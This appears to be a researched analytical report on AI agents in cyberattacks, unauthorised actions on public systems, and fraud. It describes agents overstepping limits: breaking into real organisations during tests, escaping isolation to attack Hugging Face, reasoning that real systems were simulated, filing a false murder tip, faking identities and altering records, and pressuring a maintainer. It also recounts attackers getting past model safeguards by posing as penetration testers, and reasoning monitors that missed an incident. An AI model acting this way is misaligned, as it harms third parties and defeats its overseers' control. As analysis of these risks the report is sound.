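The attack that was 80–90% automated was the work of a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Suspected Chinese state hackers set Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on roughly 30 technology firms, banks, chemical companies and government agencies, and breached several of them, as Newsmax reported in *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025). People chose the targets and designed the attack framework. They got round Claude's safeguards partly by passing the work off as a legitimate company's security testing, according to Libero's *Rilevato il primo attacco hacker gestito totalmente dall'AI, che succede?*

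GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, but later attackers could download ready-made ones. The best known is ARTEX, which a Chinese engineer published in July 2026 for authorised security testing. It turns a goal typed in plain language into commands that agents carry out, and it works with models from many companies. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies were already circulating.

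On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX. Attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, energy, healthcare and other sectors, and researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control consoles open to the internet. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that attackers mostly connected it to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributed this choice to the models' capability, low cost and lack of visible guardrails when the user describes the task as a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in). If Claude or GPT refuses to help, the attacker may therefore just switch to another model.

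IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* points out that ARTEX's break-in time of under three hours was the fastest case the FBI reported, not an average. Many headlines gave the figure without that qualification.

The FBI also said that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets. But *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, the security firm Arete's account of another campaign, concludes that AI adds scale but doesn't replace technical skill. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers, yet two of the people behind GTG-10007 were computing students, and one had interned at a security company. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, so they aren't a fair sample of what beginners achieve. There is better evidence that agents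 let small, fairly competent teams do the work of large ones than that they let people without technical skill carry out sophisticated attacks.

Governments have been among the victims. On 11 November, Reuters reported that hackers linked to Kazakhstan had used Hermes, an open-source agent framework, to steal more than 2,000 documents related to Tajikistan's national security. According to Kurir's *Zašto su AI agenti opasniji od običnih četbotova*, people gave the instructions, and the agent planned the steps, wrote and ran the programs, and recorded the results. The European Commission has confirmed that attackers used ARTEX to breach its personnel, medical and translation systems, according to *ИИ-агенты взломали критическую инфраструктуру Швейцарии* (2026).

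Warnings from Italy and Switzerland followed. On 23 November, CSIRT Italia, the Italian agency's incident response team, published a bulletin about mass break-ins by agents that worked in parallel. *AI Agents Are Now Hacking Critical Infrastructure on Their Own* (Faisal, 2026) describes one setup in which a coordinating agent assigned tasks to five others. According to the bulletin, quoted in Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme*, the team had directly observed agents compromise "a high number of systems" within hours. This is strong evidence that such campaigns happen, but it is not enough to calculate a success rate.

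Switzerland's Federal Office for Cybersecurity announced its first cases of attacks using AI agents on 24 November. According to Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI*, the office said that the attackers had succeeded in every case it knew of, and that the targets included critical infrastructure operators in at least two sectors. Two days later its director, Florian Schütz, counted five confirmed attacks, according to Moneycab's *Erste Cyberangriffe auf kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur mit KI-Agenten*. Four had succeeded, including two of the three on critical infrastructure. CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says* cites the broadcaster SRF as reporting that the targets included electricity, water and telecommunications providers. The office hasn't named the attackers.

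Four successes in five reported cases may overstate how often agents succeed, because an organisation that an agent probes and gives up on may not notice the attempt, or may not know that an agent made it. Swiss authorities received 325 reports of attacks on critical infrastructure in 2025, according to Swissinfo's *Almost one attack a day reported on critical Swiss infrastructures*. About a fifth were related to hacking, which is between one and two a week. Three attacks on infrastructure in a few days is more than usual, but it could easily be chance and doesn't prove that attacks are rising.

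### What an attempt costs

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security firm NorForge, watched a hacker's AI agents at work after finding the console the hacker had left open to the internet. Reuters reported the case on 19 October 2026, and HuffPost Greece gives the details. Starting on 25 September, the Chinese-speaking hacker sent agents against more than 1,200 websites, mainly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. They breached more than 100. The hacker gave the instructions, and the agents looked for weaknesses and broke in by themselves, using a mix of DeepSeek models and Claude Code. When they failed to break into one large company's main application, they looked for systems connected to it and got in through one after hours of trying.

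Fagerland put the cost of computing at about $5,000. That comes to

$5,000 / 1,200 ≈ $4.17 per attempt, and $5,000 / 100 = $50 per breach.

An attack pays when its chance of success p times the value V of a success exceeds the cost c of an attempt:

p × V > c, or V > c/p

About 1 in 12 of the agent's attempts succeeds, which brings the cost of each success to about $50, so any victim worth more than that to the attacker is a profitable target. A skilled person whose successes cost $2,000 each needs victims worth more than $2,000. A village clinic whose records would sell for $300 is therefore unprofitable for the person to attack but profitable to attack with the agent. The clinic, like many small hospitals and towns, may never have had good security and was protected because attacking it wasn't worth a skilled person's time.

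The figure of $50 per breach is too low for most purposes, though, because it leaves out the hacker's own time and counts every breach as a success. SharkNinja, which makes household appliances, said the agents reached only a secondary page with user manuals. Deere, which makes farm machinery, said it had no sign of access to sensitive information. If only one breach in ten yields something the attacker can sell, each useful breach costs $500.

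Success rates also vary widely between campaigns. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) describes an operation against 460 targets that obtained login data from three systems. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gives figures for two more campaigns, one by the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda and the other the October attack on cloud customers of ConnectWise, which makes IT management software.

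| Campaign | Targets | Known breaches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites (HuffPost Greece) | over 1,200 | over 100 | about 8% |
| ConnectWise customers (iAfrica) | over 2,250 | at least 162 | about 7% |
| Vapor Panda (iAfrica) | over 200 | at least 9 | about 4% |
| DeepSeek and Hermes (IANS) | 460 | 3 | under 1% |

The FBI described attempted sign-ins in the statement Anews quotes in *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), but some news reports treated all 2,250 ConnectWise customers as breached. If attempts in the 460-target campaign also cost $4.17 each, each breach cost about $640, nearly thirteen times as much as in the Reuters case. The campaigns aren't strictly comparable, though, because the ConnectWise attackers began with access to the supplier.

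Attackers have other costs too. Let m be the cost of turning one breach into money, q the chance that an attempt leads to an arrest, and L what an arrest would cost the attacker. The attack then pays when

V > m + (c + q × L)/p

Suppose sorting and selling the stolen data costs $200 in labour, and one attempt in 10,000 leads to an arrest that the attacker would pay $100,000 to avoid. With c and p from the Reuters case, a victim must now be worth more than $370 for an attack to be profitable, which again rules out the clinic. The risk of arrest adds $10 to the cost of each attempt, more than twice the cost of computing. This example uses invented labour and arrest figures, but it illustrates why policing still matters when attacks are cheap. According to iAfrica, South Korean police have arrested seven people over attacks, mostly carried out with ARTEX, on more than 90 organisations.

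Computing can also cost the attacker nothing. A French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029 in Anthropic's list, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen access keys, so other people paid for the models. He took about 140,000 records, some of which listed people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The value of the attack to him, V, wasn't financial. The break-even calculation is least informative about the attackers most likely to target water pumps, because a government that wants to frighten a town might value an hour without water far above anything a criminal could earn from it, and it has little fear of arrest.

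### Tests on simulated networks

Tests can show how far an agent is able to get in an attack. Real cases rarely do, because attackers stop once they have what they want. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, runs agents through attacks on simulated company networks and counts the steps they complete. *Schatten-KI als Geschäftsrisiko*, from the think tank cep, reports that the average number of steps models completed unaided in simulated networks rose from under 2 to over 20 in less than two years, and puts the cost of an attack at about €75.

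A simple model helps show how big that change is. Suppose an agent completes each step with the same probability s and stops at its first failure. On a long enough attack, it completes s/(1 − s) steps on average, so an average of 2 means that s is about 67%, and an average of 20 means that s is about 95%. That increase raises the chance of completing a 30-step attack, s³⁰, from roughly one in 190,000 to 23%. The model is crude because real agents retry and work around obstacles, but it shows how better reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing a long attack.

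These simulated networks have no active defenders. By the same arithmetic, a defender with a 5% chance at each step of noticing the agent and throwing it out would cut the agent's chance of completing all 30 steps from 23% to about 5%. Agents may be fairly easy to notice. The FBI said that ARTEX intrusions can produce heavy network traffic and set off alarms, although their speed makes it hard to respond (UA.News, *FBI*, citing TechCrunch). The tests are closer to a hospital whose alarms go to an inbox that somebody opens on Monday than to one with a security team that watches its network at night.

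The most prominent test involving operational technology is a study that the cybersecurity company Frenos published in October 2026. Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps of an attack. Three models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models did so in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, compared with 5.2% for the best American one.

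"Workable" is a generous description of the plans, because Frenos acknowledged that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access that they didn't have, Yeni Şafak reports. A plan to flood a pumping station is of little use if it depends on a password that nobody has stolen. The attackers in Monterrey got stuck trying to gain access, a step that a plan can simply assume. The study comprised 16,980 tests, but all of them relied on supplied information and simulated environments, and Frenos said that they did not show that AI could find targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

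Frenos has a commercial interest in alarming results, and it didn't name the models, so outsiders can't check the scores or tell whether the low-scoring models failed or refused. However, its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers used a fairly simple setup and that better tools might have raised the scores. The open-weight figure is probably more useful for judging the near future, because attackers who use ARTEX mostly choose cheap Chinese models, and the best model of that type in the study scored far below the leaders.

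### Whether old weaknesses explain the breaches

Most of these attacks exploited problems that defenders have known about for years. The agents in the Swiss cases used default or easily guessed passwords and known software flaws. The South Korean financial institutions in the FBI's alert lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second check after a password. Barracuda, a security company, had stopped working with an outside vendor without cancelling the login details for its service, and ARTEX found them. A sceptic could conclude that neglect causes the breaches and that agents are only the latest means of exploiting it.

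Neglected security mostly explains how attackers get in, and the experts whom Sabin interviewed about water and power systems agree. It explains much less well how many organisations they get into, since passwords were no stronger in 2024. The number of breaches depends on how many systems are weak, which neglect determines, and on how many of those somebody tries, which agents increase. A small waterworks that has kept its factory password for ten years without trouble was vulnerable throughout, but nobody had tried it.

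The FBI's description of ARTEX supports this reading. The FBI found the tool especially effective against overlooked systems, such as supplier portals and old services. Human attackers would be least likely to spend a day on these systems, but an agent can try them all.

Agents have also helped people find new weaknesses. GTG-10007 had agents search the software of network equipment around the clock, and in a single month one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown. GTG-50029 developed an attack with Claude that exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and that strong passwords would not have stopped. It used the attack against at least four sites. Such cases are a minority of those on record, but they weaken the claim that agents can only get in where someone has neglected basic security.

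The objection still helps in choosing defences. Changing a default password keeps out a person and an agent equally well, and it costs almost nothing. If agents relied mainly on new flaws, small organisations would have far fewer ways to protect themselves.

### Whether an attack has interrupted a service or injured anyone

By the end of November 2026, there was no confirmed case of agents running an attack that interrupted an essential service or injured anyone, though several incidents came close.

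The closest case to an agent attack on an essential service is a series of attacks on American water systems in August 2026. Sabin reports that hackers affected the water pressure in some towns, and officials there advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that played a key role in the attacks, so AI probably contributed to a limited disruption of a public service. But a person can have a model write a script and then run it without an agent, and no public evidence shows that agents chose the targets or directed the attacks.

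At about the same time, Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant and caused a four-day shutdown, according to The Telegraph. The shutdown didn't affect the country's wider power supply. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same group carried out the British and American attacks. Even if he is right, that doesn't establish that the group used AI in the British attack.

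In France, hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems to spoil food and start fires. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Iran had used "a Chinese model" in the attack. He offered no evidence, and Chinese state media denied the claim. Of these incidents, the fires came closest to injuring people, but Bessent's claim is the only basis for linking them to AI.

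In the Swiss cases, by contrast, there is good evidence of agents but little sign of disruption. Schütz reported no major outages, though there may have been minor ones, and Antipov notes that there was no information that the attackers had compromised industrial control systems. At an energy company, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed that they could remotely control the current in customers' home electric car chargers. They were criminals with a reason to exaggerate, and Anthropic doesn't report that they ever controlled the chargers.

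This record is only partly reassuring. Most attackers who have used agents so far wanted data, and a spy who has spent weeks in a ministry's network has good reason to avoid causing a blackout. The lack of blackouts may therefore reflect the attackers' goals more than their agents' capabilities.

Attackers may also have used agents more often than anyone has noticed. Fagerland could watch the website attacks because the hacker left his console exposed, and Anthropic could describe its cases because the attackers used its models. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on properly secured private hardware leaves neither kind of evidence. If that attacker's agents shut down a pumping station, the engineers would find a stopped pump and some stolen passwords, much as they would after an attack by hand.

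## Agents that act on public systems without permission

In July 2026, an agent sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder without being told to, whereas people ordered the attack on Monterrey's water utility. Anthropic disclosed the Philadelphia case and others on 9 October, in a report on how its Claude models had behaved on other organisations' websites, including those of federal, state and local government agencies. The models were running in tests or doing Anthropic's own work, and nobody had told them to cause harm.

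Agents may act on public systems without permission when they work around an obstacle instead of stopping, take actions their instructions don't address, mistake a real system for a simulated one, or amplify one another's errors.

### Working around an obstacle

Most of the behaviour in the October report is what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*. In one test, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, so the model found the real form and submitted it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several similar cases. When a university's public analysis tool returned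 an error, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in the university's server to finish its calculations. A later model, Claude Mythos 5, accessed property data that a local government normally charges for.

The café owner's agent needed the same persistence to replace her expired insurance certificate. The difficulty is that a broken page and a fee both block the task, but only the fee is intentional.

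Claude models also sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports that the forms were incomplete and that the department did not process them. It dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025.

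OpenAI reported that its agents had unintended interactions with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Mint cites a Wall Street Journal report for the stronger claim that agents hacked sites linked to the SEC and the Commerce Department during a long test in September. The research lab Transluce recorded a crude, failed attack on the Education Department's site by agents presumed to be linked to OpenAI. Neither article reports any damage.

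### A gap in the instructions

On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page had a form asking for information about an unsolved homicide. The agent wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

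The Anthropic model that made a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder had been told not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage quoted by The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, that these instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. Most people given the same rules would still know not to invent a murder tip, because they know what the police do with tips. No list of prohibitions can cover every page on the internet, so an agent has to infer what else it shouldn't do.

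Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Officials didn't explain why the filter caught it, so it's hard to tell whether the filter would catch another. A vague tip might waste a detective's afternoon, but one that named a real person could do much more harm.

The dispute over an AI agent's access to Georgia's vote counts is about what an agent has permission to do. An Anthropic researcher was using Claude, apparently Mythos 5, for a statistics project that needed public data. Without being told to, the model requested an access token (a digital credential) from the state's public dashboard and used it to retrieve aggregate counts. According to CBS News' *Anthropic AI bot accessed public Georgia voter data, officials say*, the company and the state agree that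 the agent didn't enter the voter registration system or obtain individual records.

Anthropic and Georgia's Secretary of State's office described the agent's access to the data differently. Anthropic said that the information was normally available for a fee. The office said on 26 October that the data came from its free public hub, and that Anthropic had confirmed that the agent did not bypass a paywall (Outlook India, 2026). Both statements about the price could be true, because the totals could be free on the hub while the underlying file costs money. According to Anthropic's spokesperson in *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data* (Wickert and Groves, 2026), the counts can be derived from voter data that the state provides for a fee.

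Georgia, which owns the system, says the agent got the data "just as anyone else in this country can". Anthropic, the operator, says nobody asked the model to request the token. But agents take many steps that nobody specifically asked for. The company has since blocked this kind of action, so it evidently doesn't want agents to do it. Even so, this is a weak example of an unauthorised action, and by Georgia's account it may not be one.

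### Mistaking a real system for a simulated one

Anthropic's most serious incidents happened in cybersecurity tests that asked Claude to break into fictional companies. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and the models attacked real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company database containing several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

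Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software would be unacceptable if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which was correct. An agent could make a similar mistake on a city's website, because developers often build a test version that looks just like the live one.

### Agents that amplify one another's errors

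Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Checking each agent's permissions separately would not have revealed what the agents could do together.

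Agents could also together cause harm even when each does what its owner wants. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* illustrates this with a fictional disaster in 2028. After a large internet provider fails, its customers' agents rent servers elsewhere. The other providers' agents mistake the surge for an attack and lock customers out. Companies switch to their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and the power utilities' agents impose rolling blackouts. Self-driving cars lose their connections and stop in the road, blocking ambulances.

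A simple model shows how such a cascade could get out of hand. Suppose each mistaken action leads other agents to take k more mistaken actions on average. If k is below 1, a single error produces

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

errors in total. That is 2 errors when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the errors keep multiplying until someone intervenes or there are no more agents to affect. The value of k depends on which agents are connected, so testing them one at a time can't measure it. A power company could install an agent that passed every test and still make a regional failure more likely. The essay suggests that AI companies test how different models interact and publish the results. It gives no real example of such a cascade among AI agents, however, and its closest comparison is a stock market flash crash.

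### Delays in discovery and notice

| Case | Agent acted | Anthropic found it | Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |
| Georgia vote counts | date not published | by 8 October | 8 October |
| Visa applications | disputed: August 2025 or May 2026 onwards | late September | 8 October |
| First three break-ins | April 2026 onwards | 24 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one organisation |
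| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | by September |

The Philadelphia police learned of the tip 81 days after the agent sent it, and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 of those days to find the tip, because it had not checked what the agent had done, and another nine to report it. If PJ Media's dates are right, the State Department did not hear of the first visa applications for about 14 months.

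Most of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything. The police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it, and neither of the two companies that Anthropic reached in July had detected the break-in to its own systems. Hugging Face is an exception. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

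The public can find out about an incident even later. Georgia officials knew on 8 October, but the story came out on 25 October, when Axios reported it. A source told Axios that the Trump administration had urged the state to disclose the incident sooner, but this is unconfirmed.

Searching old logs is a large job and can miss incidents, especially when the search relies on an agent's own explanation and that explanation is wrong. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but left out the transcripts that contained the fourth break-in. A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. According to Anthropic, this found the four known incidents and no others as severe. The company also tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the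 environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Anthropic's models attacked real systems after being told they were offline. The UK AI Security Institute removed that complication by deliberately giving models internet access. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, by Liu and Gold, reports that the institute ran 122 cybersecurity challenges with safeguards lowered. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest.

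In the most serious case, an agent created several fake identities to get human reviewers to accept malicious code into a publicly used software project. It also contacted people directly to persuade them to run the code. After someone challenged its actions, it altered earlier records and considered starting again under a new identity. The institute said it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception aimed at a real person. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

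Ten of the 122 runs (8%) went wrong, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14% if the runs were independent. Some of those runs included more than one of the 19 actions, so dividing 19 by 122 to get 16% would overstate the share of runs that went wrong.

The interval covers only chance variation among runs of this kind, and the difference between these runs and ordinary use is probably much larger. The models were told to solve hacking challenges, their safeguards were lowered, and Anthropic said that nobody had specifically restricted how they could use the internet. None of this applies when someone asks an agent to renew a library card. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce such behaviour because they favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles.

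The rate varies widely even among cybersecurity tests. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%, which is roughly 1/1,900 of the institute's rate. Anthropic's tests weren't meant to involve the internet, so most of its runs may have given agents much less opportunity to reach real systems. Neither figure is a good estimate of the rate when members of the public use agents.

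The institute has since tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. Because the rates count only completed attacks, they depend on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. Astra might have been no more inclined to attack than its predecessor and simply better at it, but real targets would still be at greater risk.

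### Faulty tests or a dangerous disposition

In July, Anthropic described its break-ins as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. One outside partner had built all the test environments, and proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly argues that, across the industry, the places where companies remove models' safeguards are less controlled than anyone assumed. The October cases also had little effect, and Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic's new protections blocked all of them in the company's tests.

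By September, however, Anthropic had revised its view of the break-ins. It concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured what they were already doing, and had recklessly pursued their tasks even when this could cause harm.

The company reached this conclusion partly by restarting Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and editing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on the model's actions, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system, so a lack of information does not fully explain the model's behaviour. The July report had also described it as encouraging that the unreleased model stopped by itself. When Anthropic reran that incident, the model continued the attack in most cases, so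 it may have stopped by chance the first time.

Training could plausibly produce such a disposition. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Several models that Anthropic had released misbehaved less, as did the same model before this training. The company had found problems in more than 10% of its production training environments during a review in spring 2026. But it could not identify a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and that tendency didn't increase during training.

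Other evidence comes from outside hacking tests. Claude retrieved Georgia's counts for a real research project. Anthropic (2026) also describes an incident that a faulty test environment cannot explain. An agent running on OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

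The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are more inclined to overstep. Astra's result suggests they are, but Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident suggests otherwise. In the replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so even the 30% rate may not carry over to real systems. But more capable agents do cause more damage when they overstep. Haiku 4.5's actions resulted in a message in a spam folder, whereas Mythos 5 got malicious software running on other people's machines.

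Both explanations seem partly right, since a faulty test gave the models an opportunity and something about the models led them to take it. Anthropic noted that many of its October cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, and faulty public websites create such tasks too. Better tests would prevent most of the incidents seen so far, but they would not make agents safe to use on a city website that breaks halfway through a form.

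### What logs from ordinary use could settle

The expected number of unauthorised actions in ordinary use can be written as

N × b × u

where N is the number of tasks, b is the share in which an agent meets an obstacle or a gap in its instructions, and u is the share of those in which it then exceeds its permission. If the incidents are mainly due to faulty tests, u should be close to zero when agents do ordinary work with their safeguards on. If they reflect a disposition that grows with capability, u should remain substantial in ordinary work and rise as models become more capable.

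Suppose agents carry out ten million tasks on public websites and meet an obstacle in 5% of them. If they respond to one in a thousand of those obstacles with an unauthorised action, they would take 500 such actions, compared with 25,000 if they did so for one in twenty.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long task can contain hundreds, so the rate per task could be much higher. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each output were independent, about 2% of tasks with 200 completions would include a circumvention, though the true figure may be far lower.

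Outside researchers could settle much of this with random samples of logs from customers' agents. They would have to count every obstacle, including those where the agent stopped, and record which model was running and how serious any violation was. Comparing models on equally difficult tasks would show whether u changes with capability. The researchers should also ask website owners what they had permitted, because in Georgia the owner and the operator described the same action differently.

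METR has agreed to investigate the four break-ins by Anthropic's models, with at least eight weeks of wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff. The investigation should help explain why those models acted as they did, but it isn't designed to measure how often customers' agents act without permission. Anthropic also plans to search more of its employees' use of Claude. That would be closer to ordinary use, although people who build AI models probably give agents harder tasks than most customers do.

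### Whether a harmless incident can damage trust in an election

Axios reported the Georgia incident nine days before the 3 November midterm elections, when more than a million people in the state had already voted. Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger responded that Georgia's voting systems aren't connected to the internet and the state uses paper ballots and audits. The agent's actions didn't affect these safeguards, which are good reasons to trust the count.

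The incident could still damage trust. The headline of the Cybernews article that quotes him, *Claude randomly accessed voter data in US state Georgia*, could easily make readers think of names and addresses, and not everyone will read far enough to learn that the data were totals. The company and the state also gave different accounts of the supposed paywall, and the public learned of the incident 17 days after the state did. Someone who already suspected fraud could treat this as evidence of a cover-up. But many voters may never have heard of the incident, and the explanation about paper ballots may have reassured some who did.

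Neither Outlook India nor Wickert and Groves report any measurement of trust in the vote after the disclosure. Wickert and Groves mention an Atlanta Journal-Constitution survey in which majorities of Democrats and Republicans supported more regulation of AI. But that question wasn't about the vote count, and the newspaper already had the results when it first covered the incident, so the survey can't show how people reacted.

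To measure the effect, a pollster would need to have asked Georgians before 25 October whether they expected an accurate count, and to ask the same question afterwards. Polling another state at the same times would help separate the effect of the incident from that of the rest of the campaign. But with 1,000 people in each Georgia poll, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about four percentage points, so a smaller loss of trust could go unnoticed.

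An experiment could detect smaller effects if it had enough participants. Researchers could randomly assign people to read that an AI had bypassed a paywall to reach voter data, that it had used a free public website, or nothing about the incident, and then ask everyone about the count. They could still do this long after the election, but it would measure the effect of reading a short text in a survey, whereas voters in October also heard the news from candidates and friends.

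## Fraud, intimidation and help with physical attacks

Fraudsters, blackmailers and people planning violence want to deceive or hurt someone, whereas nobody wanted an agent to send the Philadelphia police an invented murder tip. Chatbots could already advise these people on how to do it, and agents might also do the work that comes after the advice. Prasad Patibandla, who directs research at an Indian centre for cyber intelligence, expects criminals to use agents to find vulnerable people on social media, talk to them and coordinate the later steps of a crime, according to The New Indian Express. The cases that Anthropic has documented match only parts of this prediction.

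### Fraud by conversation

A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to run fake members on them. The apps advertised their members as human, but about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Messages and matches used up a quota, which users could refill with in-app coins.

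Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or up to

2,360,000 / 25,000 ≈ 94 messages per user.

Someone who typed a message every minute for eight hours would send 480 a day, so the studio would have needed about 350 people working at that rate every day to send as many messages by hand. In a similar case in 2025, scammers used a bot on the messaging service Telegram to generate their dating messages, but they presumably still had to carry on each conversation themselves.

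To make the apps seem genuine, the studio paid gig workers to do what Claude couldn't fake. They appeared in the same feed, took live video calls and followed users on social media. Another company's model suggested three replies for these workers to choose from. The studio's software generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

This agent was fairly limited. Users came to the apps on their own, so Claude didn't have to find them, and its personas followed a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Almost all the benefit to the studio came from keeping thousands of conversations going at once.

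Claude's safeguards did little to stop the scheme. The instructions given to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single chat revealed the payments or the deception. In a few of the chats Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but stayed in character.

The 25,000 figure counts people who talked to a persona. An unknown share of them lost money, and Anthropic gives no figure for what users spent. Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, without putting a number on it. In this case, it notes that the network was much larger than the 2025 one but used no new techniques.

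Police statistics would have trouble capturing AI-assisted fraud. A man who spent $200 on coins can report the loss, but he can't tell the police whether he was writing to Claude or to a gig worker. Any official figure that relies on victims' reports will therefore miss cases in which the deception worked well. Investigators would need the operator's records to identify those losses.

### Extortion and hidden payments

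In the extortion cases Anthropic describes, people still decided how to turn the stolen data into money. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom. Another criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data from a single victim.

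It makes sense for a person to negotiate when that much is at stake. Automating the negotiation would matter more for small demands, just as low-cost break-ins make a village clinic worth attacking. An agent could try to persuade thousands of pensioners to pay $200 each, much as Claude kept up conversations with the dating apps' users.

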